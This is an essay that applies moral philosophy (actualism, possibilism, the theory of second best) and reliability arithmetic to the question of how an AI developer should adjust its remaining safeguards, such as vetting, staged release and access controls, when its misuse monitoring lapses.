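The same reasoning applies to a developer that has stopped monitoring but carefully maintains all its other safeguards. It is doing what it ought to do if it won't monitor. But it has that conditional duty only because it is neglecting the monitoring, and careful vetting doesn't change that. If it could resume monitoring tomorrow, it ought to. (It can no longer monitor what customers did last month, so it has no remaining duty for that month, though it still failed in its duty then.) A regulator that orders a stopgap should therefore also order the developer to resume monitoring, and should say that the stopgap ends when monitoring resumes.

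### A replacement for the missing monitoring

A stopgap need not come from the original package. Suppose the developer could monitor but won't, whether or not it also makes every customer plug in a physical security key before using the model. The key would do little except inconvenience customers if the monitoring were running, but without monitoring it keeps out criminals who have stolen a customer's password.

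| What the developer does | Value |
|---|---|
| Monitors without the lock | 10 |
| Monitors with the lock | 9 |
| Adds the lock without monitoring | 6 |
| Does neither | 2 |

Like the weekly phone calls, the lock isn't part of the best course. Actualists want the developer to fit it because, without monitoring, the lock gives 6 rather than 2. Possibilists want the developer to leave it off, but they can add a conditional duty to fit it if the developer isn't going to monitor. A developer that remembers only the advice to leave the lock off will end up with 2, though possibilists can fairly reply that they also told it to monitor.

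Securitists think the developer ought to monitor and leave the lock off if it could ensure the monitoring by deciding now. Otherwise, they think it ought to fit the lock. If the developer is unable to monitor, now or later, all three groups want the lock.

Michael McKinsey proposed in 1979 that people have several levels of duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with Ben, who has three buttons. Pressing the first kills one person, the second two and the third three. Ben presses the third, so he fails in his primary duty to press nothing, a secondary duty to press the first button and a third-level duty to press the second. By the same count, a developer that neither monitors nor fits the lock fails in three duties, and one that fits the lock but does not monitor fails in two. A regulator can therefore consistently tell a developer that fitting the lock was better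 than doing nothing but still not good enough.

### Two kinds of "ought"

In *Moral Obligations*, Timmerman and Cohen develop two versions of the mixed view, which they call hybridism. The view is possibilist about what is right and actualist about what to do next.

In the simpler version, the developer's only moral obligation is to monitor and leave the lock off. In a separate, practical sense of "ought", it ought to take the least bad course that it can now make sure of. If it can't make sure of the monitoring, it ought, in this practical sense, to fit the lock.

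The other version includes two kinds of obligation. The first depends on the character you actually have, and the second on the character you would have had, with the same skills and capacities, if you had always met obligations of the first kind. For a company, culture would have to stand in for character. A developer that has cut corners for years may be unable to ensure that it will keep monitoring. It still has an obligation of the second kind to monitor if the same developer with a better record could have ensured this.

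The two-obligation version can demand too little of newcomers. Timmerman and Cohen imagine a person who comes into existence fully grown, with a bad character and no past. She has never failed in an obligation, so there is no better character to compare hers with, and this version demands less of her than the simpler one does. The closest business equivalent is a start-up with careless founders. It would be strange to excuse it from monitoring because it hasn't had time to misbehave, so the simpler version looks better suited to companies.

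Cohen and Timmerman also defend hybridism by pointing to verdicts that are bound to change before anyone can act on them. In a case they borrow from Jacob Ross, Satanists are about to kidnap Sally and corrupt her. Whatever she resolves today, she will kill her child in five years, although she will be able not to when the day comes. Today she can influence only how painful the death will be. According to securitists like Portmore, Sally now has a duty to carry out the less painful killing, because it is part of the best course she can now make sure of. But on the day itself she will be able to spare the child and will have a duty to do so, which means that today's duty is certain to be reversed, however well she behaves in the meantime.

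Ross tried to solve this by requiring Sally to meet the securitist standard at every moment from now on. Cohen and Timmerman reply that those moments include today, when the standard still selects the less painful killing. They also argue that a fully rational person can't decide now to do something later if she knows she will have decisive reason not to do it when the time comes. Securitists may therefore be asking for decisions that no fully rational person could make.

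The developer with unreliable successors has a milder form of this problem. In December its managers plan for a spring without monitoring and order the locks. The new managers will be able to monitor in the spring, so they ought to. The December plan is still sensible, because people often take precautions against things that nobody should do, such as burglary. But the new managers may read the plan as permission not to monitor, so it should say that they are still obliged to.

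For hybridists, the moral obligation doesn't change in this way, because it is always to follow the best course one can. The practical "ought" still changes between December and the spring, because it depends on what the developer can ensure at the time. Hybridists therefore confine the reversal to advice about limiting damage, where people expect the answer to change with the circumstances.

### If the developer could stop instead

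The developer could also withdraw the model, and is usually free to do so. Suppose releasing the model with the full package is permissible, not releasing it is permissible, and releasing it without monitoring is wrong. If the developer won't monitor, withdrawing may often be the right answer, but a puzzle Joe Horton published in 2017 shows that an obligation to withdraw doesn't follow from these assumptions as easily as it seems to.

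Two children are in deadly danger. You can do nothing, save one child and lose both your arms, or save both children and lose both your arms. You may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so large. It would be wrong to save only one, because you could save the other without losing anything more. So it seems you ought to save neither child rather than only one. But surely morality shouldn't discourage you from saving a child.

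Horton's solution depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to give up your arms to save one child, you can't justify leaving the other by pointing to the loss of your arms. You ought to save both, or failing that, one. Pummer objects that this is too lenient toward people who are unwilling to make the sacrifice. Suppose two people each keep their arms and let the children die, but one was willing to make the sacrifice and the other was not. On Horton's account, only the willing person did wrong. A regulator that followed this approach would be stricter with developers that had shown some willingness to pay for safety, so developers would learn not to show any.

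Pummer instead rejects the inference. In his example, you can press either of two buttons, and each will drop you into a pit of hot coals, where you will die in agony. The first button saves a hundred children. The second saves the same hundred and another child's foot. You may press neither. Pressing the first is wrong, because you would be letting a child lose a foot for nothing. Yet it would be absurd to say that if you aren't going to press the second, you must let the hundred die. Pummer concludes that you have a conditional permission: if you aren't going to do the best thing, you may do the next best thing or nothing.

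This permission depends on why the lesser option is wrong. Saving one child is wrong because you could have saved two. A nasty remark is worse than silence, so if you aren't going to say something nice, you ought to say nothing. An unmonitored release could be like either. If it is better than no release, and wrong only because a monitored release would be better still, the developer may have a conditional permission to carry on with the other safeguards. If it is worse than no release, the developer ought to stop. The comparison with a rescue also makes the developer's choice look better than it is, because someone who saves one child puts nobody else at risk, while a model without monitoring may endanger people who never agreed to it.

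Pummer adds that if you could save one, two or three children for the same sacrifice and aren't going to save all three, you may save two or none, but not just one. Similarly, a developer that won't monitor should still keep the rest of the package, including the vetting, or stop, at least where keeping the rest adds little burden. Pummer also argues that refusing a better option can sometimes make the lesser one worse than doing nothing. Suppose you give up both arms to save a child's left arm, when the same sacrifice could also have saved another child's life. Pummer thinks this is arguably so disrespectful to the second child that doing nothing would be better. If monitoring took almost no effort and would prevent serious harm, people exposed to an unmonitored release could reasonably feel the same way.

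Philosophers disagree about how widely these rescue cases apply. Horton and Pummer have used them to argue that people who give to charity ought to give where it does the most good. Sinclair (2018), in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?*, argues that their inferences fail. Releasing a commercial product is even less like a rescue than giving to charity. The cases are a good reason to distrust the quick argument for stopping, but they don't show that the developer may carry on.

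### Predicting one's own failure

Suppose a developer refuses to hire anyone to monitor its model because it would only dismiss them in the spring. *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People* (Timmerman and Swenson 2019) discusses a similar excuse. Gabi has $500. If she keeps it until tomorrow, she will be able to save three lives, but she would buy a tablet instead, and nothing she decides today would change that. Knowing this, she buys the tablet today so that she won't do anything wrong tomorrow. Actualists seem committed to saying that she has done nothing wrong. Yet she seems just as blameworthy as if she had waited until tomorrow to buy it.

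Timmerman and Swenson also compare two cases in which John sees a child drowning, thinks he could easily save her, and is too lazy to try. In the first, if he had tried, sharks he doesn't know about would have killed him before he reached her. In the second, he would have started swimming, remembered an appointment and turned back. The child would have died either way, but John seems to be to blame for her death only in the second case. A developer whose cloud provider stops passing on records is like John in the first case, while one that expects to cut its own budget is more like John in the second.

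Timmerman and Swenson think actualists can explain these judgments by tracing blame back to earlier choices. If Gabi is selfish because she has made selfish choices for years, she can be to blame for buying the tablet even if buying it is now permissible. If she never had any control over her character, they think excusing her is more plausible. They also suggest that John is to blame for the child's death because he could have saved the child through a series of steps, each of which he would have had a duty to take. No such series was available in the case with the sharks. This second explanation suits companies because it doesn't require any one person to control the whole series. The present managers could hire the staff and the next managers could keep them, so the company can be to blame for the lapse even if neither group could have prevented it alone.

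A keeper can therefore cite its own likely failure as a reason to take precautions. A developer that expects to stop monitoring should order the locks and warn its customers. But the same prediction is a bad reason for doing less if the developer could decide today to keep monitoring, because it is then only announcing what it intends to do. The case is harder if the developer can't bind its successors and would do harm by staging a release that they won't monitor. It then has a good reason not to stage the release, but it may still be to blame for becoming a company that can't rely on itself to keep monitoring.

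When a developer predicts that its future managers will not pay for monitoring, regulators have to judge that prediction from outside. They should be most suspicious when accepting it would save the developer money. They can test the prediction by offering the developer a contract that would bind those managers to pay. A developer that is really worried about them has good reason to sign it.

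## Is the best incomplete package simply the full package minus the missing part?

A developer that knows its monitoring will lapse may do better to change the rest of its safety package, even though the obvious plan is to leave it as it is. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives an everyday example of why such plans can fail. Suppose you have promised friends your chocolate cake and discover that you forgot to buy the chocolate. Following the rest of the recipe would give you the nearest thing to the cake you promised, but you would do better to buy one from a bakery or make something else.

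A developer can decide both whether to stage a release and how long to wait before adding each new group of customers. Whoever designed the package chose the original wait assuming that somebody would be monitoring, so a longer or shorter one may be better once nobody is.

### What Lipsey and Lancaster proved

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting all the others won't necessarily produce the best outcome still available, known as the second best. For example, under idealised assumptions, an economy makes the best use of its resources when every good sells for the cost of producing one more unit of it. Real economies never manage this everywhere, and governments can make things worse by enforcing the rule wherever they can.

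Gradoz reprints Lancaster's recollection of the example he used. One industry is competitive, another is a monopoly that nobody can change, and the third is a government-regulated monopoly. Under the usual rule, the government would set the regulated price at the cost of producing one more unit. Lancaster found that it should generally set the price higher. Roughly, this is because the other monopoly already overcharges, so too many buyers would switch to the regulated firm if it sold at cost.

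In symbols, let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the value of an outcome, and let G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describe the limits on what is possible. Write Fᵢ for the rate at which F changes as xᵢ increases, and Gᵢ for the same rate in G. At the best outcome, for every i,

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ.

The left side is the rate at which you could swap xₙ for xᵢ without changing the overall value. The right side is the rate at which the limits allow you to swap them. If the two rates differed, some swap would be an improvement, so this wouldn't be the best outcome. Now suppose that something forces one pair out of balance:

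F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1.

Lipsey and Lancaster maximised F again with this extra constraint. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out the steps. The condition for each remaining pair becomes

Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Gᵢ/Gₙ) × Bᵢ, where Bᵢ = (1 + μHᵢ/βGᵢ) / (1 + μHₙ/βGₙ).

Here β and μ measure how much slightly relaxing the original limit and the new constraint, respectively, would change the best achievable result, and Hᵢ measures how far a small change in xᵢ would shift the pair that is out of balance. If Bᵢ is 1, the old condition still holds for the pair to which Bᵢ applies, but under the theorem Bᵢ need not be 1.

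The theorem doesn't rule out Bᵢ = 1, so it doesn't prove that all the other conditions must change. The original paper suggests that they must. Goodin (2012), in *The Bioethics of Second Best*, quotes Lipsey and Lancaster as writing that the economy can reach its new optimum "only by departing from all the other Paretian conditions", meaning the conditions for the ideal outcome. Goodin prefers what he considers a weaker claim, that the second best need not resemble the ideal in any respect. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, object that the theorem never established anything stronger. They are right about the proof, but they blame Goodin for an overstatement that appears in the paper he quoted. Gradoz reports that Lancaster later admitted to writing his part quickly, with "some sloppy mathematics which made it into print".

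According to Wiens, later economists found that all the old conditions still hold only if F and G both meet certain separability conditions. Roughly, this means that the variables don't affect one another's worth or cost. That would be surprising in an economy with thousands of products, but less surprising in a package of three safeguards.

### Three packages that look the same until something lapses

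Let x be how slowly the developer widens access and z be how much it monitors. In each package below, the best plan is 3 units of each. The value V counts the drawbacks of safeguards as well as their protection, so more of a safeguard is not always better.

- **Complements:** V = −x² − z² + xz + 3x + 3z
- **Substitutes:** V = −x² − z² − xz + 9x + 9z
- **Separable:** V = −x² − z² + 6x + 6z

The important difference is the xz term. It is positive in the first package, so staging is worth more when there is more monitoring. This could happen if the developer learned from monitoring what to fix before admitting the next group. The term is negative in the second package, so staging is worth less when there is more monitoring, perhaps because the two mostly stop the same misuse. The safeguards in the last package are separable because it has no such term. Its value is the sum of one part that depends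 only on staging and another that depends only on monitoring.

Now suppose the monitoring falls to 1 and stays there. The best amount of staging is the point at which a little more would add nothing, so take the rate at which V changes with x and set it to zero:

- complements: −2x + z + 3 = 0, so x = (z + 3)/2 = 2
- substitutes: −2x − z + 9 = 0, so x = (9 − z)/2 = 4
- separable: −2x + 6 = 0, so x = 3

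| Package | Value before the lapse | Value if staging stays at 3 | Best staging after the lapse | Value at the best staging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 9 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Substitutes | 27 | 23 | 4 | 24 |
| Separable | 18 | 14 | 3 | 14 |

A lapse can therefore call for less, more or the same of what remains. If the developer leaves its staging unchanged, it loses 4 in every case. Adjusting the staging recovers 1 of that loss when the safeguards are complements or substitutes. With the separable package, no adjustment helps, so the full package minus the missing part is the best incomplete package.

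If the monitoring stops altogether, the result is worse for complements. Staging at 3 is then worth 0, the same as doing neither. A board that considered only keeping the staging at 3 or dropping it would be choosing between two equally bad options, when staging at 1.5 would be worth 2.25.

### Counting the safeguards that are left

Philosophers have drawn the broader lesson from the theorem that an option can have more of the ideal's features and still be worse. Anyone who denies this needs a principle that Estlund, in his book *Utopophobia* (2019), calls Superset. According to Superset, if a set of conditions is valuable as a whole, adding more of those conditions always makes things better, whichever ones you already have.

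For the developer's package, Superset implies that vetting and staging together are better than vetting alone, which is better than nothing. It doesn't compare vetting alone with staging alone, since neither includes the other. Estlund thinks such rankings can't be inferred from the value of the full set alone, and he calls this mistake the fallacy of approximation. Superset fails if staging without monitoring does harm. If staging still helps without monitoring, Superset gives the right ranking, but a developer that reached it by counting safeguards would have been right by luck.

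Hammerton and Patra adapt a medical example from Estlund. A doctor prescribes a rub for your sprained ankle and drops for your dry eyes. If the pharmacy has run out of drops, you should still use the rub. Suppose instead that the doctor prescribed pill A for a dangerous heart condition and pill B for A's debilitating side effects. If you can get only B, there are no side effects for it to treat. If you can get only A, you have to find out whether its side effects are worse than the untreated heart condition, and knowing that A was half of the prescription doesn't help you find out.

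They also criticise Superset for ignoring amounts. Suppose your financial adviser tells you to put an extra $1,000 into your pension because the government will match it, but you have only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, you should pay in the $900. If it instead gives a single $1,000 bonus to people who pay in at least $1,000, your $900 earns nothing extra and you would do better to keep it. Under either policy, paying $900 is closer to the plan than paying nothing. Safeguards can have thresholds too. A fence around nine-tenths of a swimming pool doesn't give nine-tenths of the protection of a complete fence, because a small child can walk through the gap.

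The pension bonus also shows why Hammerton and Patra think philosophers rely too heavily on Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem. The theorem assumes that value changes smoothly, so it doesn't cover a bonus that starts at exactly $1,000. In Goodin's best-known example, his ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If he can't get one, he would probably prefer a week-old black Jaguar to a new silver Toyota, although the Toyota shares two of the ideal car's three features. The theorem doesn't apply here either, because colour isn't a quantity that a buyer can increase or decrease. On Hammerton and Patra's account, anyone who picks the Toyota because it shares more of those features has misjudged which car is more like the Rolls-Royce, by ignoring how luxurious each one is. A developer makes a similar mistake if it keeps two safeguards out of three and thinks it has two-thirds of the protection.

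### When resemblance is a good guide

Hammerton and Patra don't think approximating an ideal is always a mistake. When people can't work out the value of their options directly, they use resemblance to the ideal as a clue. The strength of the argument then depends on how likely it is that the option that looks better is better. In their example, someone pricing plain gold pieces from one foundry can rank them by weight with certainty. Weight is still a good guide to the price of gold jewellery, though fine craftsmanship can matter more. It is almost useless if the collection includes an 1837 sovereign and a bangle that Princess Diana wore.

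By the same reasoning, a developer can use resemblance to the full package as a guide if each remaining safeguard does some good on its own and they don't interact much. Hammerton and Patra argue that a developer can sometimes know this without knowing enough to calculate the value of each option. Suppose your doctor posts you two bottles of pills for two minor, unrelated conditions, and you lose the instructions. You don't know how much good either pill does, but you have reason to think that each helps whether or not you take the other. Similarly, a developer might know that its vetting is aimed at criminals and its staging at accidents without being able to quantify the benefit of either. But if it has no idea whether the two interact, it can't tell whether resemblance is a good guide.

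Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, suggests that the answer depends on how we measure closeness. Suppose the ideal setting of some control is 7 and only settings below 6 are possible. The best of those may be 2, so getting as near as possible to 7 could be a mistake. But if we describe the options by things that are good in themselves, each of which adds separately to the total and is always better in greater amounts, Schwarz thinks the best available option is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. For a safety package, those things are presumably the harms people avoid and the benefits they get from the model. A developer that cuts its staging from 3 to 2 can therefore get closer to the package's purpose even though it departs further from the written package.

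### A cap on monitoring

The three packages above illustrate the lesson that philosophers draw from the theorem, but on Wiens's reading they aren't cases of the theorem itself. He points out that the theorem starts from a constraint on the balance between two things, not a cap on the amount of one thing.

Wiens imagines ranking possible societies by their equality e, freedom f and security s, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of a society is e × f × s, and the three trade off so that f + e²s² = 1. In the best society, freedom is about 0.67, and equality and security are each about 0.76. If something caps equality at 0.6, the best remaining society has the same freedom but more security, about 0.96. The condition for balancing freedom against security hasn't changed. He finds this unsurprising, since a society with less equality needs more of something else to make up for it.

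The developer's packages behave the same way. The rule for staging was to slow the rollout until a little more delay was no longer worth it. After the monitoring falls to 1, that rule still gives the best answer in all three packages, and only the resulting amount of staging changes. If the package's designers write down only the number 3, the developer will keep applying it after the reason for it has gone. The designers would do better to record how they arrived at the number as well.

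An example of a constraint on balance is a budget rule that gives the vetting team four times as much as the monitoring team, whatever the total budget. By the theorem, such a rule could also change the best balance between vetting and staging, even if the developer were still free to set that balance.

Wiens's own example of this kind of constraint doesn't work. He supposes that a society can't strike the ideal balance between freedom and security, f/s = 2se², and says that nothing prevents it from striking the ideal balance between freedom and equality, f/e = 2es². Multiplying the first equation by s and the second by e turns both into f = 2e²s², so a society that can't meet one can't meet the other. Lancaster's regulated monopoly is a better example, because the government there could follow the usual rule but shouldn't. Wiens's mistake doesn't affect the distinction between the two kinds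 of constraint.

The effects of a cap are also harder to predict than Wiens suggests. In his formula, security is worth less when there is less equality, which alone would be a reason to have less security. Security rises anyway because, with less equality, each increase in security requires giving up less freedom. Lapses can have the same effect, since a developer that stops monitoring can use the spare staff and money to do more of something else.

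A shared budget can link safeguards that don't otherwise interact. Suppose a separable package is worth −x² − z² + 8x + 8z and the developer can afford only 6 units in total. The best plan is again 3 of each. If monitoring falls to 1, the developer has 5 units left for staging and should use 4 instead of 3. So a developer checking whether its safeguards are separable has to consider its budget as well as what the safeguards do.

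### When nobody knows how the safeguards interact

Many developers won't know which kind of package they have. Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *Towards a Theory of Third-Best* (1977) that in some situations ignorance is a reason to follow the original rules. He was writing about governments that face an obstacle they can't remove and whose effects are costly to learn. He calls it informational poverty when they don't know whether the obstacle has raised or lowered the best setting of a policy.

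Ng assumes that each step away from the best setting does more damage than the one before. A step in the right direction therefore helps less than an equal step in the wrong direction hurts. If both directions are equally likely to be right, the government does best on average by keeping the original rule's setting.

The complements and substitutes above fit this argument exactly. Suppose monitoring has fallen to 1 and the developer thinks it is equally likely to have either package.

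| Staging | Value if complements | Value if substitutes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 13 |
| 3 | 5 | 23 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 13 |

Staging at 3 isn't the best choice for either package, but it is the best choice for a developer that can't tell them apart.

Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity* (2017), replies that Ng's argument begins in an economy where everything was ideal until one thing went wrong. No government has ever been in that position. If a real government doesn't know which way to move a tax, Ng's reasoning becomes an argument for the status quo, because it implies leaving the tax where it is, whether or not the ideal rule would put it there.

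Following the ideal rule in one place can do harm when it cannot be followed everywhere. Lipsey (2012) shows this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* with a model economy that has three goods. The ideal rule is to tax none of them, but one has a 10 per cent tax that nobody can remove. If a second good is taxed at up to 9.6 per cent, abolishing that tax makes people worse off on the whole. If the fixed tax is 100 per cent, the same is true of any tax of up to 61 per cent on the second good. Roughly, the second tax was stopping people from buying too much of that good in place of the one with the fixed tax.

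Ng answered that if any status quo deserves to stay, economics is no use to policymakers. He gave the example of a smoky factory, which a government should tax without first working out every effect on the rest of the economy. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017), Lipsey agrees about the factory but says it isn't a case of informational poverty, because everyone knows there should be less smoke. He advises keeping the status quo only when people can't tell which way to change it. In *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both theories are formally correct, but Lipsey still thinks Ng's main rule applies only where the ideal rule is already in force.

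Lipsey calls that situation "empirically empty", and he is surely right about national economies, but it is ordinary for safety packages. A developer may have been following the whole package until the day its monitoring stopped. If the package was good, its staging is already where the original rule put it, and Ng and Lipsey both advise leaving it there for now.

Ng and Lipsey disagree about a developer that never followed the package. Suppose its staging has always been at 2. Ng would have it move to 3, while Lipsey would have it stay if the best setting is as likely to be below 2 as above it. Which advice is better depends on how much the developer can learn from the number in the package. If it believes that the best setting is now either 2 or 4, as in the table, going below 2 gains nothing, and moving to 3 raises the average from 13 to 14. If the package's designers more or less guessed,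 their choice of 3 gives the developer no reason to move.

The developer may also have adapted to weak monitoring. Say its safeguards are substitutes, its monitoring has been at 1 for years, and it has found by trial and error that staging works best at 4. A regulator that made it return staging to the written 3 would reduce the value from 24 to 23. This is the same mistake as abolishing the second tax in Lipsey's model.

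Lipsey also doubts that each step away from the best setting always does more damage than the last. Once a tax on peanuts is high enough that people stop buying them, raising it further makes no difference. If the damage kept growing instead, a high enough tax could reduce a whole community's welfare to nothing. The damage from slowing a rollout must level off too, because once the developer is admitting nobody new, it can't admit any fewer. Where the damage is levelling off, a small step in the right direction can gain more than one in the wrong direction loses. A developer in that position would have a reason to experiment, even if it didn't know which direction was right.

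Ng's rule also depends on even odds. If the developer thinks there is a probability p that its safeguards are complements, and otherwise takes them to be substitutes, the best staging on average is 4 − 2p. That is 3 at even odds and 2.5 at three to one in favour of complements. The stakes matter too. If the odds are even but the same error would do three times as much harm with substitutes as with complements, perhaps because staging too little would let more misuse through, the best staging is 3.5. The developer should therefore move some distance from the original setting if it has even a weak reason to think that the safeguards interact in one way rather than the other, or that one error would be worse than the other.

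Lipsey thinks policymakers shouldn't use scarce research on markets where they have no idea which way to move, because they have so many others to attend to. But a developer has only a handful of safeguards. If it found out whether they were complements or substitutes, it would get 6 from complements or 24 from substitutes, an average of 15. If it leaves its staging at 3 without finding out, it can expect 14. Finding out is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 1 unit of value, and the developer might learn a good deal just by admitting the next two groups of customers at different speeds.

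## How much is a remaining safeguard worth when another is doubtful?

A developer that knows whether its safeguards are complements or substitutes knows which way to adjust them. It still has to work out whether each one's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, often before anyone can be sure the monitoring will last.

Safety engineers usually begin with the chance that harm gets past each safeguard. Say that 20 per cent of attempts to misuse the model would get past the access controls and 10 per cent would get past the monitoring. Half would get past the staged release, which stops the other half because the developer hasn't yet admitted the people who would make those attempts. (These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.)

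If the safeguards are independent, an attempt that gets past one is no more likely than any other attempt to get past the next. The developer can then multiply the probabilities:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01.

Only one attempt in a hundred gets past all three, although the best safeguard on its own lets through one in ten.

### What the access controls are worth

Without the access controls, harm gets past monitoring and staging with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The access controls lower that probability to 0.01, so their value is a reduction of 0.04.

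If the monitoring lapses, the probability that harm gets through is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 with access controls and staging, and 0.5 with staging alone. The access controls now reduce the probability of harm by 0.4, ten times as much as before, although nobody has improved them. This is because the monitoring would have caught nine in ten of the attempts that the access controls stopped, and now it catches none.

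So if the safeguards are independent, "the package is broken anyway" is a bad reason to stop vetting customers. The lapse is still serious, because harm gets through ten times as often as before even if the developer keeps everything else.

The result changes if staging works only by giving the developer time to fix what the monitoring reports. In that case, staging prevents nothing after the monitoring lapses, and the access controls are the only barrier left. Harm gets through with probability 0.2 if the developer keeps them and 1 if it doesn't, so keeping them lowers that probability by 0.8.

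| Safeguards in place | Harm gets through if staging works alone | Harm gets through if staging relies on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Access controls and monitoring | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Monitoring and staging | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Access controls and staging | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Access controls only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Staging only | 0.5 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the rows with staging but no monitoring. A regulator could therefore test the package thoroughly while every safeguard was running and still not know how much protection would be left after a lapse.

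*Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature* (Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi, 2017) sets out the terms engineers use for these quantities. A component's Birnbaum importance is the chance that the system works if the component works, minus the chance that it works if the component has failed. Two components' joint reliability importance is how much more important one is when the other works than when the other has failed. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. With access controls in place, staging has an importance of 0.01 while monitoring works. If staging can work alone, its importance rises to 0.1 after monitoring lapses, so the joint importance is −0.09. If staging relies on monitoring, its importance falls to 0 after the lapse, so the joint importance is +0.01.

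### A rule for doubt

Often the developer has to decide about staging before it knows what will happen to the monitoring. Let q be the probability that the monitoring stays, and L the loss if harm gets through. Let D1 be the harm probability that a remaining safeguard removes while the monitoring works, and D0 the harm probability it removes after a lapse. (D0 can even be negative, if the safeguard does harm alone.) The developer should keep the safeguard if

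qL·D1 + (1 − q)L·D0 > the cost of keeping it.

Suppose the developer expects one serious attempt, which would cause a loss of 1,000 if it succeeded. Staging costs 5 in the same units, and the access controls stay in place.

- If staging works alone, it is worth 10q + 100(1 − q). That is never less than 10, so the developer should keep staging whatever the odds.
- If staging relies on monitoring, it is worth only 10q. The developer should keep it only if q is above 0.5.

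A regulator may think the monitoring has a 30 per cent chance of lasting, while a developer puts the chance at 70 per cent. They need to settle this disagreement only if staging relies on monitoring, because they will then reach opposite conclusions.

Doubt about the monitoring can also be a reason to keep a safeguard that would otherwise cost too much. If independent staging cost 50 instead of 5, it would be worth keeping only if q were below about 0.56. A developer that was confident in its monitoring could reasonably drop the staging.

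The developer may also be unsure whether its staging works without monitoring. Let r be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise staging does nothing once monitoring lapses. If staging costs 5, it is then worth keeping when 10q + 100(1 − q)r is more than 5. Even if monitoring is certain to lapse, r only has to be above 0.05. Staging prevents so much more harm if it works alone that a small chance of this justifies keeping it at such a low cost, as long as it can't make things worse.

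This rule assumes that the release goes ahead. Suppose the release brings benefits of 60 after the safeguards are paid for. With the whole package, the expected loss is 10, so releasing the model is worthwhile. If the monitoring lapses and staging works alone, the expected loss rises to 100. The developer should then withdraw the model, though the access controls and staging are well worth keeping for as long as it is available. If the developer had to commit before knowing whether the monitoring would last, it should release the model only if q were above about 0.44.

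### When one success is enough

The reasoning so far assumes only one attempt. If there are a hundred attempts and each success does separate damage, such as defrauding one more person, the losses add up, and the access controls are still worth ten times as much after the monitoring lapses as before.

But sometimes a single success does all the damage. Suppose that a hundred people each try once, that their attempts succeed or fail independently, and that staging works alone. With the whole package, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Without the access controls it is about 0.99, so the controls lower the chance by roughly 0.36.

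After the monitoring lapses, each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success with the access controls and a 50 per cent chance without them. Over a hundred attempts, at least one is almost certain to succeed either way, so the access controls now reduce the probability of a success by less than 0.0001. They are complements to the monitoring when there are a hundred attempts, although they were substitutes for it when there was only one.

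The developer therefore has to know how many attempts to expect and whether one success would be enough to cause the harm. If it would, keeping the other safeguards may do almost nothing, and the only useful responses may be to restore the monitoring or withdraw the model.

### When keeping one safeguard changes the odds

The rule so far treats q as fixed, but keeping one safeguard can make another more likely to last. A slow rollout might keep customer numbers low enough for the monitoring staff to cope, so that the board is less tempted to abandon monitoring.

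Let q₁ be the chance that the monitoring stays if the developer keeps staging, and q₀ the chance if it drops staging. Staging then has an additional value of

(q₁ − q₀)L·M,

where M is the harm probability that monitoring removes when there is no staging. In the example, M is 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18.

Suppose the monitoring has a 0.4 chance of lasting if the developer keeps the staging that relies on it, and a 0.2 chance otherwise. The staging's direct value is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 4, which is less than its cost of 5. But it also makes the monitoring more likely to last, which is worth 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.18 = 36. The total value is 40, so the developer should keep the staging.

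The effect can also go the other way, because a board might feel that a cautious rollout makes monitoring less urgent. Suppose staging works alone, but keeping it lowers the chance that the monitoring lasts from 0.9 to 0.5. Staging then adds 55 directly but loses 72 through its effect on the monitoring. The developer would do better without staging, unless it could first commit itself to the monitoring. If a contract guaranteed the monitoring, keeping staging could no longer affect whether the monitoring lasts.

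The developer should decide whether to sign one by comparing its price with the value of the monitoring. With the other two safeguards in place, monitoring reduces the expected loss by 90 if staging works without it and by 190 if staging relies on it.

### Safeguards that miss the same things

Even if staging doesn't rely on monitoring to work, the multiplication rule can fail because the same attempts get past several safeguards. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for the difference, based on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee. He applies it to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it, but it works for any two safeguards. Let a(x) be the chance that attempt x gets past the access controls and m(x) the chance that it gets past the monitoring. If chance alone decides what happens once we know what kind of attempt it is, the probability that it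 gets past both is

average of a × average of m + covariance of a and m.

The covariance is positive if attempts that are hard for one safeguard to stop tend to be hard for the other too. For example, suppose half of all attempts are clumsy and half are skilled. The access controls and the monitoring each stop every clumsy attempt. Skilled attempts get past the access controls 40 per cent of the time and past the monitoring 20 per cent of the time. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.1, and multiplying them gives 0.02. But the true probability of getting past both is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04.

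If staging independently stops half of these attempts, harm gets past the whole package with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01. The access controls then reduce the probability of harm by 0.03 instead of 0.04 while the monitoring works. After the monitoring lapses, they still reduce it by 0.4, because overlap between two safeguards lowers the value of having both but not the value of either one alone.

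In an extreme case, every attempt that gets past the monitoring would also get past the access controls, so the access controls add no protection while the monitoring works. An auditor might reasonably call them redundant, and the developer might drop them to save money. If the monitoring later lapsed, the developer would lack a safeguard worth 0.4.

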